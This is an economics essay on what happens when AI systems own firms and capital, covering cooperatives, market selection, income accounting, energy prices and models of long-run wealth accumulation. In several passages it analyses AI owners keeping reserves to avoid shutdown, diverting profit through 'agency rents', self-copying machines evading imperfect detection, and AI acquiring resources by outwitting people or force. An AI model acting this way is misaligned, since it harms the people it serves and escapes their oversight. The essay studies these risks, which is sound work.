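Real cooperatives don't seem to behave this way. *The Behavior of Worker Cooperatives* (Craig and Pencavel, 1992) compared worker-owned plywood mills in the Pacific Northwest with conventional ones. When market conditions changed, the cooperatives were more likely to adjust pay and less likely to adjust employment. *Wages, Employment, and Capital in Capitalist and Worker-Owned Firms* (Pencavel, Pistaferri and Schivardi, 2006) found a similar pattern in Italy. Pay in the worker-owned firms was 14 per cent lower on average and varied more from year to year, while employment varied less.

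The example suggests why, since dismissing 36 members would raise everyone else's income by only about 4 per cent. If nobody knows in advance who will be dismissed, and anyone dismissed can earn 10 elsewhere, each member has a 64 per cent chance of earning 15.63 and a 36 per cent chance of earning 10, which averages 13.6. Keeping everyone guarantees each member 15, so all of them should vote against the dismissals.

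Ward's arithmetic is right, but the goal of maximizing income per worker ignores what happens to the workers who leave. An AI owner with a similar goal, such as maximizing profit per computer, might well shrink the firm when prices rose, because computers, unlike worker-owners, can't vote against it.

### Whether competition removes owners with other aims

An owner willing to give up profit may not stay in business long enough for its aims to matter. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms that make money survive in the market and those that lose it fail, whatever their managers intended. In his view, a firm needs only to do better than its rivals to survive. In 1953 Milton Friedman went further and argued that firms generally behave as if they were trying to maximise their expected returns, because those that don't tend to lose resources. On his argument, economists could assume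 profit maximisation without believing that managers consciously aim at it.

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They define profit as the expected value today of all the money that the firm will ever pay out. In simplified form, their argument runs as follows:

1. A firm has a reserve of money and uncertain earnings. If the reserve runs out, the firm goes bankrupt.
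2. Money in the reserve makes bankruptcy less likely, but the owner cannot spend it until the firm pays it out.
3. The larger the reserve, the less an extra unit improves the firm's prospects. Above some threshold, the owner would rather have the unit now, so a profit-maximising firm pays out everything above that level.
4. The reserve therefore never grows past the threshold. Given enough time, a run of losses will almost certainly use it up.

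Suppose a firm gains 10 in a year with a probability of 0.6 and loses 10 with a probability of 0.4, so it earns 2 a year on average. If the owner's discount rate is 2.5 per cent, the best threshold for its reserve is 50. Five losses in a row would then bankrupt a firm with a full reserve, and the chance of that in any five years is about 1 per cent. Including slower ways to fail, the firm lasts about 74 years on average. A more patient owner, with a discount rate of 2 per cent, would keep up to 60 in reserve, and the firm would last about 126 years on average before it too failed.

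A firm that pays out less than it earns on average can do better, because its reserve tends to grow without limit. For a firm that pays out a fixed amount c each year, Dutta and Radner give the formula

chance of never failing = 1 − e^(−2 × (m − c) × R / σ²),

where m is average yearly earnings, R is the starting reserve, σ² is the variance of earnings (a measure of how much they fluctuate) and e is about 2.718. In the example m is 2, R is 50 and σ² is 96. If the firm pays out 1 a year, it has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If it pays out the full 2, it has none.

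This safety lowers the value of the owner's payouts. At a discount rate of 2.5 per cent, the profit-maximising firm's payouts are worth about 77 today, while the safer firm's payout of 1 a year is worth at most 40, even if it continues forever. Investors therefore seem to have good reason to put their money in the profit-maximising firm.

Dutta and Radner answer that some businesses can earn more than their investors require. If investors require a return of 5 per cent and a business could provide 8, its manager can pay them 5 and use the difference to build up the reserve. Suppose new profit-maximising and cautious firms keep arriving. The profit-maximising firms eventually fail, while some of the cautious ones never do, so cautious firms accumulate. After a very long time, almost none of the remaining firms are profit maximisers.

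The foundation-owned firms fit this account rather well, since they are financed more by owners' capital, grow more slowly and live longer. But an owner hasn't necessarily done badly when its firm fails, because it may have received generous dividends for 74 years and can use them to start another. Firm survival therefore doesn't show which owners end up with the wealth. Unless the owner refuses to sell, takeovers could also change the result, because a large reserve may attract a bidder who wants to pay it out.

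Other models give different answers. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and natural selection in markets*, found that selection favours profit-maximising firms, but that the market's long-run behaviour doesn't match models that assume every firm maximises profit. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that a firm with market power can outlast its rivals by hurting them more than it hurts itself, for instance by giving up 10 in profit to cost a competitor 30. Competition puts pressure on firms that waste money, but it removes owners with aims other than profit much less reliably.

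### How AI owners would differ

Dutta and Radner's argument about reserves doesn't depend on who the owner is, so it also applies to AI owners. An AI owner that valued the firm's survival would hold back more cash than a profit maximiser. It might have a special reason to do so if the firm paid for the computers the AI ran on, because bankruptcy could then shut the AI down. A pension fund with shares in a thousand companies has much less reason to worry about losing one.

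The good record of foundations applies less easily to AI owners, because people run foundations. Thomsen suggests that foundation board members do a decent job without a profit motive because they identify with the foundation's purpose, and because a successful company brings prestige and more money for charity. Thomsen also notes that foundation ownership is most common in countries with high trust and little corruption. A board member who neglected the company would face criticism from colleagues and the press. An AI system might care about its reputation too, but we can't assume it does just because foundation boards seem to.

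Foundations also have charters that outsiders can read and enforce. In Denmark a government agency must approve changes to the charter, and it can replace the board if necessary. An AI owner with secure control has no such supervisor, and its goals may not be written down. Owners can neglect even written goals. The US Congress limited foundations to 20 per cent of a company's voting shares in 1969, partly because it worried that their managers would become absorbed in the business and neglect the charity. An AI system that spent years running a company might drift from its original goals in the same way, particularly if its developers kept training it on the company's results.

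Finally, unlike foundations, AI systems can copy themselves. Dutta and Radner found that their result fails if others can copy the most productive business instantly and without limit. The copies would compete for investors' money until none had any surplus to spend on other aims, and only profit maximisers would get funding. If good management were all that made a business productive, AI could bring the market much closer to this case, because a rival could install the same software within days. But a rival can't copy a mine, a patent or a power connection that quickly, so their owners could still have money to spend on aims of their own.

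Copying also creates a risk that a thousand firms run by the same AI system will all make the same mistake in the same week. Danish foundations don't share this risk, because they have different boards, which make different mistakes. A reserve that would keep one firm going through a few bad years might be too small if its customers, suppliers and lenders were all failing too.

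## Working out what people still receive and what AI owners buy

An AI-owned firm that charges the same prices and pays the same wages as any other firm still differs in one way, which is that its profit does not go to people. To see how much people would lose, suppose an economy produces goods worth 100 in a year. Workers receive 55 of this as wages, and the owners of capital (land, buildings, machines and companies) receive the other 45. If AI owners hold a third of the capital, they receive 15, and people receive

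55 + (2/3 × 45) = 85

before tax.

The year's accounts don't show whether people are now poorer, because that depends on how the AI owners got their capital. If they took over people's capital without paying for it, people have lost 15. If they built new capital, and the economy would have produced only 80 without it, people are 5 better off.

### Ireland's output and Ireland's income

Ireland already has accounts like these, because foreign multinationals produce so much of its output. Ireland's Central Statistics Office (2026) reported in July that gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the country produces, grew by 8.0 per cent in 2025 after inflation, while personal spending grew by only 2.6 per cent.

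Gross national income (GNI) is the usual measure of what residents receive. Ireland's Central Statistics Office put GDP at €602.4 billion in 2025 and GNI at €430.0 billion, so residents received about €71 of every €100 produced. In current prices, GDP rose by €40.5 billion from the year before, while GNI rose by only €1.6 billion. In an economy with many AI owners, GDP could likewise grow rapidly while people's incomes barely rose.

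The office also publishes a modified GNI, which was €334.0 billion, or 55 per cent of GDP. Only part of the other 45 per cent leaves the country as profit. About €172 billion of the gap is net income flowing abroad, largely the profits of foreign multinationals. Another €16 billion is the income of companies that have moved their legal home to Ireland. The remaining €80 billion is depreciation, the value that patents and leased aircraft lose as they age. Depreciation doesn't flow abroad, but residents can't spend it. Similarly, the AI owners' 15 includes the cost of replacing worn-out machines, so they have less than 15 for anything new.

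A split of profits leaves out some of what Irish people gain from the multinationals, including tax. Euronews (2026) reports that ten multinationals pay more than half of the country's corporation tax. If a government took 20 per cent of the AI owners' 15 and spent it on people, people would have 88 instead of 85. Customers also gain, whoever owns the firm. The buyers of the invented firm's 45 units gain about 1,010 from them, which is not included in the 85.

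The comparison with Ireland has limits. Profit that leaves Ireland reaches people in other countries, so the gaps would cancel out if every country's accounts were added up. An AI owner's income would still be missing from the total that people receive. Foreign shareholders also want much the same things as Irish people, such as houses, food and holidays, but an AI owner might spend most of its money on electricity and computers, which would change prices for everybody else.

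### Competing for the same energy

Suppose the economy has exactly 100 units of energy to sell each year, and people spend 20 per cent of their income on it. If people receive the whole income of 100, they spend 20 on energy, and the price is 20 / 100 = 0.20 per unit. Now suppose that AI owners receive 15 of the 100 and spend 80 per cent of it on energy. Total spending on energy becomes

(0.20 × 85) + (0.80 × 15) = 17 + 12 = 29,

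so the price rises to 0.29. People's 17 now buys about 59 units, and the AI owners' 12 buys the other 41. People's income has fallen by 15 per cent, but their energy use has fallen by 41 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the energy supply cannot grow, that everyone pays the same price, and that both groups spend the same fraction of their income on energy however expensive it gets. It also assumes that AI owners spend everything they receive, that total income stays at 100, and that the split stays at 85 to 15 after the price changes.

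AI owners buy little besides energy, so other goods become cheaper and people are less than 41 per cent worse off overall. Suppose the economy also makes 80 units of other goods, which cost 1 each at first. Total spending on them falls from 80 to 71, so their price falls to about 0.89. People buy about 77 units, only 4 per cent fewer than before. At the new prices they could still afford 85 per cent of the energy and 85 per cent of the other goods they bought before, so on average they lose no more than they would if the AI owners wanted exactly what people want. A household that spends most of its income on heating would do much worse than average.

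The loss can be larger if the price of energy affects how income is split, because energy owners gain when energy becomes more expensive. In each row below, AI owners would receive 15 if energy still cost 0.20.

| What the AI owners own | Energy price | People's income | Energy people buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No energy, only a share of other sources of income | 0.28 | 86.5 | 62 units |
| 15 per cent of every source of income | 0.29 | 85 | 59 units |
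| 75 of the 100 units of energy and nothing else | 0.36 | 72.7 | 40 units |

In the last row, the AI owners' purchases raise the price of what they sell. Their income then rises, so they buy more energy, which raises the price again until it settles at 0.36. A forecaster who knew only that AI owners had 15 per cent of income before prices moved could therefore badly misjudge what people would end up with.

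If the higher price led investors to build enough power stations to supply 145 units, the price would return to 0.20 and people could buy 85 units. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) points out that humans use only about 0.1 per cent of the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. A shortage might therefore last only as long as it takes to build enough solar panels, although these need land, which is also scarce.

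### Korinek's model of people and machines

In the energy example, AI owners simply appear with an income, and the number of people never changes. *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) offers a model in which both depend on the economy. It treats people and machines as two populations that each supply labour and each absorb output, such as food for people and electricity for machines. For each population,

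next period's number = G(x) × this period's number,

where x is the amount of output that each member absorbs and G is a growth function. At one particular amount, the subsistence level, G equals 1 and the population stays the same size. A second equation requires the two populations together to absorb everything the economy makes:

output absorbed by people + output absorbed by machines = Y.

In the simplest version, output depends on labour and on one fixed resource T, such as land or energy:

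Y = T^α × (a × H + b × M)^(1 − α).

Here H is the number of people, M is the number of machines, a is the productivity of each person, and b is the productivity of each machine. In a competitive market, α is the share of output that goes to whoever owns the fixed resource. The formula adds the two kinds of labour together, so in this model a machine can do anything a person can.

Suppose T = 100, α = 1/2 and a = 1, and every person and every machine needs 1 unit of output to subsist. Then Y = 10 × √(H + b × M). Without machines, the economy supports 100 people, who together produce 100 units and consume 1 each.

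Now add a machine that is exactly as productive as a person (b = 1). It raises output by only about 0.5, because it has to share the same land with everybody else, but it absorbs 1. In the long run, each such machine leaves room for one person fewer. A machine with the same upkeep as a person has to be more than twice as productive before it adds more than it absorbs. Korinek's general condition is that people do best with no machines at all if

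(1 − α) × b / (a machine's subsistence level) < a / (a person's subsistence level).

With b = 4, the first machine adds about 2 and absorbs 1, so people can gain from having it. Korinek calls the full set of populations that the economy can sustain a frontier. Where the economy ends up on it depends on who owns the fixed resource:

| People's share of the fixed resource | People | Machines | Output |
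|---|---|---|---|
| All of it, before machines exist | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All of it | 133 | 67 | 200 |
| Half | 93 | 218 | 311 |
| None | 0 | 400 | 400 |

When people own all of the resource, each person earns only 0.25 by working, a quarter of what they need, and gets the other 0.75 as rent. The machines earn just enough to keep running. Korinek suggests that one could say either that people own the machines or that the machines are "emancipated but broke". If people own only half of the resource, the economy produces three times as much as it did before machines existed but supports fewer people.

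When people own none of the economy, it consists entirely of machines that produce for other machines. Output is highest in this case, so anyone judging by GDP would consider this economy the most successful of the four. The model doesn't require the machines to be conscious or to enjoy what they absorb.

*The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) gives horses and humans as its first example of two populations living in symbiosis. That symbiosis ended when tractors made horses useless on farms. Horses owned no land, so they had no rent to live on once nobody needed their labour. People do own land, and the model suggests that this matters more for their future than whether they can still find work.

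Korinek lists several ways machines could acquire the fixed resource. They might start out with some of it, or save up and buy it because they are more productive or more patient than people. They might also get it outside the market, by outwitting people or by force. The 2018 model adds "agency rents", income an intelligent machine can keep because its owners don't fully control it, such as profit an AI manager spends on its own projects.

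If machines keep getting more productive, Korinek finds that human wages and human numbers both fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

1. People keep the whole benefit of the fixed resource, because machines have no property rights.
2. Machines have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into what people consume.
3. Machines cannot do without some product that only human labour can help to make.

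The energy example violates the second condition, and it would be hard to find an economy that didn't, since people and computers both need power. Relying on the third condition means betting that machines will always need some human skill, not just one that other people enjoy. That leaves the first condition, which is why Korinek's policy proposals include reserving some resources for people.

The model's weakest part is its account of human population, since people in rich countries have fewer children than they could feed. Korinek and Stiglitz reply that the population could shrink without anyone starving, if many people decide they cannot afford the space and education they would want for their children. They also expect people to gain a great deal at first from trading with AI systems, which would mostly need things that matter little to people, such as silicon. Competition for land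 and energy would come later, so an early boom would be poor evidence that it will never come.

Korinek has also tried to measure how much of today's economy machines absorb. The 2019 slides count consumption as human absorption (68 per cent of American GDP in 2018), investment as machine absorption (18 per cent) and government spending as shared (17 per cent). The total exceeds 100 because the country imports more than it exports. Korinek considers the machine figure far too low, since most spending on such systems appears in company accounts as a running cost. But people own these machines and build them to make money for themselves, and the 18 per cent measures what the money bought without showing who chose to buy it.

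The same caution applies to Korinek's estimate, given to the Darden School of Business, that the machine part of the economy had grown at double-digit rates for a decade while the human part almost stagnated. Korinek counted technology companies such as Google as artificially intelligent agents, but these companies have human shareholders.

### Machines that copy themselves

In Korinek's model, people are safe as long as they own the fixed resource. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which people own all the electricity and all the firms but can still end up with nothing, even though no AI system owns anything or plans to take over.

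Each machine in this economy lasts for one period and can make new machines and consumption goods. Its software determines how many copies of itself the machine makes before it starts making consumption goods, and the software installs itself on every copy. People can't change the software, but they decide how much electricity each machine gets and can switch any machine off.

Suppose that when n machines share the available electricity, each makes 9 / (n + 1) units. With two machines, each makes 3 units. One unit replaces the machine and the other 2 are consumption goods, so people get 4 consumption goods in total. This is the most they can get, compared with 3.5 from one machine and 3.75 from three. With eight machines, each makes only the 1 unit needed to replace it, and people get nothing.

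Suppose a copying error produces some machines that make 1.1 copies of themselves on average instead of 1. The effect depends on how much buyers know about the machines they buy.

If buyers can read the software perfectly, they pay nothing for the faulty machines, and the market can keep those machines from spreading. A firm that has one could sell the machine's 1.9 consumption goods, but its 1.1 copies would be worthless and the electricity would cost 2. The firm would lose 0.1 by running the machine, so it leaves the machine off. Ely and Szentes prove that no self-copying machine can spread when prices work this way.

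If buyers can't tell the machines apart, all machines sell at the same price and get the same amount of electricity. The faulty line grows by 10 per cent per generation at first, and at that rate it multiplies a hundredfold in about 48 generations. As the number of machines grows, each gets less electricity and makes less. The machines still make their copies first, so they make fewer consumption goods. The only stable outcome has eight machines and nothing for people. Electricity is then free and firms earn no profit, so people still own everything but earn no income from it.

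Ely and Szentes are most interested in the case between these two, where buyers see an imperfect measure of how many copies a machine made. Suppose the measure can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, and small errors are more common than large ones. (The percentages below assume that the likelihood of an error falls linearly with its size, reaching zero at 0.1.) A sound machine makes 1 copy, so its reading is between 0.9 and 1.1. Buyers can safely reject any machine whose maker had a reading above 1.1. They have no reason to penalize a reading of 1.08, because sound machines produce such readings too.

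| Copies made | Chance of a reading above 1.1 | Growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 1.05 × 0.875 = 0.92 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.01 × 0.995 = 1.005 |

The machine that makes 1.05 copies dies out because buyers reject its copies too often, but the one that makes 1.01 copies spreads, even if buyers destroy every copy they reject. When the excess is small, halving it halves the copying advantage but cuts the chance of detection to a quarter. So however accurate the measure is, a small enough excess still helps a machine spread. Ely and Szentes conclude that unless buyers can see the software perfectly, the only stable outcome is that people consume nothing.

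This result concerns only where the economy can settle, not how long that takes. At 0.5 per cent per generation, the faulty line needs more than 900 generations to grow a hundredfold. With a measure ten times as accurate, it would need about 90,000. If a generation takes a year, people would have plenty of time to notice. If AI systems could replace themselves every day, 900 generations would take two and a half years, and 90,000 would take about 250 years.

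The proof also relies on errors near the limit being very rare. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would have a 5 per cent chance of catching the machine that makes 1.01 copies. That is more than its 1 per cent advantage, so the argument would no longer show that the machine spreads. The buyers in the model don't pool what they know, although the average reading from a thousand machines with the same software would easily separate 1.01 copies from 1. The people in the model cannot rewrite software or go back to an earlier version, as real developers can.

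These objections make the extreme outcome unlikely in any economy where somebody is checking on the AI systems. But the market still fails, because buyers pay less for a faulty machine only if they can see the fault. An AI system that diverted 1 per cent of a firm's output to its own upkeep might look the same as one that had an unlucky year.

### Whether firms need human customers

Many people doubt that an economy could run without human customers, since somebody has to buy what firms make. Reich (2026), in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, describes asking AI enthusiasts in the San Francisco Bay Area who will buy their products after AI has destroyed millions of jobs, and getting no answer. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, quotes a more formal version of the argument from the writer Martin Ford. Ford argues that full automation must lead to decline because,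 in a mass-market economy, the people who buy the products also depend on jobs for their income.

In the circular flow of income, an AI owner that receives a firm's profit can spend it just as households would have done. If the AI owner doesn't want what the firm now makes, the firm would have to switch to something else, perhaps computers. The economy of 400 machines is a counterexample to what Korinek calls the fallacy that "humans are necessary to provide demand for goods".

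The objection holds for individual firms. A business that prints funeral programmes or sells groceries needs human customers, and it may fail if those customers lose their income, even if total spending does not fall.

It may also be right for a while about the whole economy, if AI owners soon have all they want and leave the rest of their money idle. Firms could not then sell everything they made, and would cut production and jobs. The economist Larry Kotlikoff takes up this worry in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, starting from the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say's idea that supply creates its own demand. The idea fails when people or AI systems hoard money. A government could respond by giving households more to spend, and a central bank could cut interest rates. Imas notes that economists and technologists disagree widely about how much growth AI will bring, but that all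 the forecasts in one collection are positive. Those forecasts are for total output, which can grow while people's part of it shrinks.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the same facts as Reich but worry instead that the economy could keep running well while it gradually stops producing for people. Consumer spending makes up roughly 70 per cent of a rich economy such as the United States, and firms serve people because people have this money. In their view, if AI systems take over the work, people will have less to spend, and firms will turn to customers who have more.

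Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but control a small part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because they must bid for land and energy against much richer buyers.

A critical essay, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, gives three reasons to think that people would keep most of the money:

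- If AI systems receive no wages, all the income from their work is capital income, which goes to humans.
- If they do receive wages, competition may push these down to what it costs to run them, since it is quick to make more computers.
- If the wages stay higher than that, governments can tax them at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people.

The essay still expects economic power to become very concentrated, but among humans.

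Its first reason assumes that humans own the capital, so it doesn't hold when AIs own it. The second matches the outcome in Korinek's model where machines are emancipated but have no money, which lasts only while machines own none of the fixed resource. The third is the most useful where AI owners already exist. A 50 per cent tax on the AI owners' 15 would raise people's income from 85 to 92.5. In the energy example, the price would fall from 0.29 to 0.245 and people could buy about 76 units instead of 59. But the government has to find the AI owners and make them pay, which is hardest when they hold their own keys and nobody can trace them.

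*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers what happens if AI systems manage their own earnings but respect human property. The result may be a "dual" economy, in which people and AI systems build up capital side by side. Inequality among people might be fairly limited, because they would still work with human-owned capital. But the paper predicts that the human economy's share of the total would gradually vanish.

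People's income can rise even as their share of the total shrinks. Suppose their income doubles from 85 to 170 while AI owners' income grows from 15 to 15,000. People then have about 1 per cent of the total, but they may well be able to buy more than before of the goods that firms can produce in any quantity. If the energy supply is still 100 units, though, and each group spends the same fraction of its income on energy as before, people can buy less than a third of a unit. To get more, they would have to own some of the energy and refuse to sell it.

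## Tracing who owns the capital in the long run

Whether people still own any energy in a hundred years, or any other capital, depends largely on how fast their wealth grows compared with that of AI owners. Suppose AI owners begin with 1 per cent of all capital and people have the other 99 per cent. If the AI owners' wealth grows faster by a constant gap g (0.05 for 5 percentage points a year), then after t years of continuous growth

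AI owners' wealth / people's wealth = (1/99) × e^(g × t).

The two sides are equal when e^(g × t) reaches 99, which takes ln(99) / g years, or about 4.6 / g. AI owners hold half of all capital after about 92 years if the gap is 5 percentage points, and after about 31 years if it is 15.

AI owners' share of capital grows slowly at first. With the 5-point gap, they still have only 9 per cent after 46 years. Starting with a hundredth as much capital, 0.01 per cent, would only double the time they need to own half, from 92 years to 184. The size of the gap and how long it lasts matter more, and the gap may not stay the same for a century.

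### Where a gap could come from

An owner's wealth grows with the return on it and with any wages the owner saves, and shrinks with spending:

growth rate of wealth = return + (wages − spending) / wealth.

Suppose people and AI owners both earn 7 per cent a year on capital. If people spend their wages plus 5 per cent of their wealth each year, their wealth grows by 2 per cent. If an AI owner has no wages and reinvests everything, its wealth grows by 7 per cent, or 5 points faster. The gap would be the same if the AI owner also spent 5 per cent of its wealth but earned 12 per cent.

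A gap that comes from higher returns is less likely to last than one that comes from higher saving, because an owner's size eventually limits its returns but not its saving. An investor often gets a high return by finding bargains that others have missed. An AI owner with a tenth of all capital could hardly buy bargains on that scale without raising their prices, and one that owned nearly everything would earn whatever the economy as a whole earned. Up to a point, though, returns can rise with size. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) mentions that America's largest university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that the larger the endowment, the higher the return.

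The formula also treats all human wealth as if it had a single owner. Suppose instead that 1 per cent of it belongs to families that save as much and invest as well as the AI owners. After 92 years, the AI owners would hold about a third of all capital instead of half, these families would hold another third, and everyone else would hold the rest. The AI owners' share would never rise much above half, but everyone else's share would still shrink towards zero.

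### Ramsey's conjecture

In 1928 Frank Ramsey conjectured that patient people would eventually own all of society's capital. Becker proved this for the steady state in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980), assuming that each household has a fixed discount rate and cannot borrow against future wages. Everyone in the model earns the same return, so the result comes only from differences in saving.

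Suppose people have a discount rate of 4 per cent and an AI owner has one of 2 per cent. The process runs as follows:

1. Capital is scarce at first, so an extra machine is very useful and earns 5 per cent. People value next year's 1.05 at 1.05 / 1.04, which is more than the 1 they give up today, so they save. The AI owner saves too.
2. As capital accumulates, each extra machine adds less and the return falls.
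3. At a return of 3 per cent, people value next year's 1.03 at only 0.99, so they sell some of their capital and spend the money. The AI owner values the same 1.03 at 1.01, so it buys.
4. The AI owner stops adding capital when the return reaches 2 per cent. By then people have sold everything and live on their wages.

In *On Ramsey's conjecture*, Mitra and Sorger prove that in a similar economy the most patient household ends up owning all the capital after a finite time, rather than only getting closer to it.

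People may not be much poorer as a result. Suppose that workers always receive two-thirds of output and that machines never wear out. At first people own all the capital, the return on it is 4 per cent, and they receive the whole output of 100. Once the AI owner has bought their capital and saved until the return is 2 per cent, the economy has nearly three times as much capital and produces about 141, of which people receive 94 in wages. They no longer own any capital, but their income has fallen by only 6 per cent because the AI owner's saving has made their work more productive.

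People who sell their capital can rely on wages only if the economy still needs their work. Restrepo (2025) studies an economy in which computing power can do everything of economic value. A person's wage there settles at the amount that the computing power needed to do the same work could earn elsewhere. If that computing power costs 500 a year, no firm will pay a person more than 500 for the work. Labour's share of income falls towards zero. People who sold their capital while wages were high would have little besides these wages to live on.

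An AI owner might not be the patient household, since GPT-4o's answers about delayed money looked much like those of many people. Ramsey's conjecture also fails in some models, for instance if households value wealth for its own sake. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin model an economy where new households keep arriving with no wealth. In some cases, less patient households then also keep some capital, presumably because the newcomers make capital scarcer, which keeps its return up. New copies of AI systems might have the same effect if each started with no wealth.

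### Which investors survive

Becker's households face no risk. In real markets, an investor also needs to judge risks well, and an AI owner might be better or worse at this than people are. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley have studied which investors keep their wealth in the long run. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, rank investors by a survival index:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − error in beliefs.

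The discount factor is 1 / (1 + discount rate), so patience raises the index. The error is the average of ln(true probability / believed probability) over the possible outcomes, weighted by their true probabilities. It is zero for an investor whose beliefs are correct. Any investor whose index is below the highest vanishes, meaning their spending eventually falls towards zero.

Suppose the economy has a good year half the time:

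| Investor | Discount rate | Believed chance of a good year | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4% | 50% | −0.039 |
| Slightly overconfident AI owner | 2% | 55% | −0.025 |
| Very overconfident AI owner | 2% | 60% | −0.040 |

The slightly overconfident AI owner drives people out of capital ownership, even though they understand the risks better, because its patience makes up for its mistake. The very overconfident AI owner narrowly loses to them.

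This outcome is harsher than Becker's. In Blume and Easley's model, people can sell claims to all their future income, including wages. Impatient people do so, spend the money early, and end up with almost nothing to live on. Becker's model prevents this by banning borrowing.

The index predicts survival only if markets are complete, so that investors can trade claims on every possible outcome, and the economy's total output stays within fixed bounds. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, explain what happens when these conditions don't hold. If output keeps growing, survival also depends on the shape of an owner's u (the value it gets from spending). For owners with u(s) = s^k / k, where k is less than 1, we must add k times the growth rate to the index.

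Suppose output grows by 5 per cent a year, everyone's beliefs are correct, and people's u is proportional to √s, so k is 0.5. Their index rises from −0.039 to −0.014. The AI owner has k = −1, so the value of its spending rises towards a ceiling, and its index falls from −0.020 to −0.070. People end up with everything, although they are less patient than the AI owner. The AI owner expects to be much richer later, when extra spending will be worth little to it, so it has less reason to save now. In a fast-growing economy, an AI owner that is soon satisfied may be less of a threat to people's wealth than its discount rate suggests.

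When markets are incomplete, investors with correct beliefs can end up poorer than investors with wrong ones. If some investors are too optimistic about an asset, they may push its price so high that investors with correct beliefs prefer to spend their money rather than invest it. The optimists then save more and may end up richer. So being right about the economy would not guarantee that people keep their wealth, or that AI owners gain it.

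Blume and Easley also consider investors who simply follow rules. The winner is an investor who saves at least as large a fraction of its wealth as anyone else and divides its investments according to the true probabilities. Dividing investments this way corresponds to the Kelly rule, a betting formula that maximises the average growth rate of wealth. Suppose an investor can repeatedly make a bet that it wins 60 per cent of the time, gaining or losing the amount staked. The Kelly rule is to stake 20 per cent of its wealth each time, which typically makes wealth grow by about 2 per cent per bet. Staking half typically makes it shrink by about 3 per cent. An AI owner with u(s) = s, which never has enough, would stake everything because that gives the highest average outcome, and would lose it all the first time it lost a bet.

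### Trammell and Patel on human heirs

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past. When owners accumulated more machines, workers became scarcer relative to machines, so wages rose and returns fell. They think it will probably be right about a future in which robots can replace workers, because extra machines will no longer need extra hands. In such an economy, they expect almost everything to go eventually to those who

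- start out richest;
- are the most patient, or save as if they were;
- invest in the way closest to the Kelly rule; and
- are most willing and able to commit themselves and their heirs to this behaviour.

The essay is about human owners and their heirs, who use AI systems as machines and investment advisers. AI owners would do badly on the first point, since they would begin with little. Trammell and Patel advise people in that position to take unusually large risks, though most of them will go bust. If a thousand AI owners took such risks, the few that succeeded might end up among the richest. AI owners may also have an advantage on the fourth point. Human fortunes tend to end when an heir spends them, and Trammell and Patel note that it may be much easier to commit an AI system to a policy than to commit a person to one.

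They also expect a growing share of income to go to foundations and charitable trusts, especially those that commit to spending slowly. An AI system that ran such a trust on its founder's instructions would not be an AI owner. But if those instructions could not be changed and required the trust to reinvest most of its earnings, people would have as little access to the money as if an AI owned it.

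In *Dos Capital*, a reply to the essay, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Trammell and Patel simply assume that humans remain the main owners of capital. He argues that the best returns would go to AI systems told to pursue them, so if AI systems may own capital, they will end up with all of it. This conclusion is too quick, because the returns an AI system earns for a client go to the client. AI owners would have a return advantage only if they invested better for themselves than equally capable AI systems invest for people. Without that advantage, they would have to save more than people do to end up with all the capital.

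Other critics doubt that property would survive such a change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Dos Capital*, compares relying on it to waving a claim written in crayon at the sea. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, by the researcher Jan Kulveit, argues that a property right is often just a row in a database, which a state enforces if it has the power and the will. A forecast that treats property as secure therefore also makes an assumption about who will govern. This could change the growth formula's result in either direction, since a government might confiscate the AI owners' wealth, or AI systems might take people's.

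Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) objects that, unless labour becomes worthless, capital can take nearly all income only if it accumulates for ever. People will keep building machines only while an extra one earns enough to cover its loss of value and the return savers want. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want a 3 per cent return, an extra machine has to earn 33 per cent a year, however many machines already exist. If the return falls below that, accumulation stops and workers keep part of the income.

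This is a good reason to doubt that wages' share of income must fall to zero, but not to think that people will keep the capital. Becker's impatient households lose all their capital in an economy where accumulation has stopped.

### What happened to the landowners

In most of Europe before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning aristocracy owned most of the capital, controlled politics and lived on rent. It was in an excellent position to finance the new factories and railways, yet within one or two centuries it had become a minor part of the economy, in many countries peacefully. Many people expect that humans could live off their capital, as these aristocrats did, even if AI did all the work.

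The most valuable kind of capital has changed before. Factories earned more than farmland, and people who started with little could grow rich by building them. People who own the wrong kind of capital could fall behind again. According to Trammell and Patel, about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in property, mostly their homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or computers. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of household-held shares in public companies, while the poorer half own 1 per cent.

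Owning a little of everything would help, but nobody can easily do that. An index fund holds large listed companies, while much of the growth during a technological revolution happens in new firms. Private firms held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today, and small investors mostly cannot buy shares in them. Even investors who do buy shares may have little influence over the managers, who know far more about the business.

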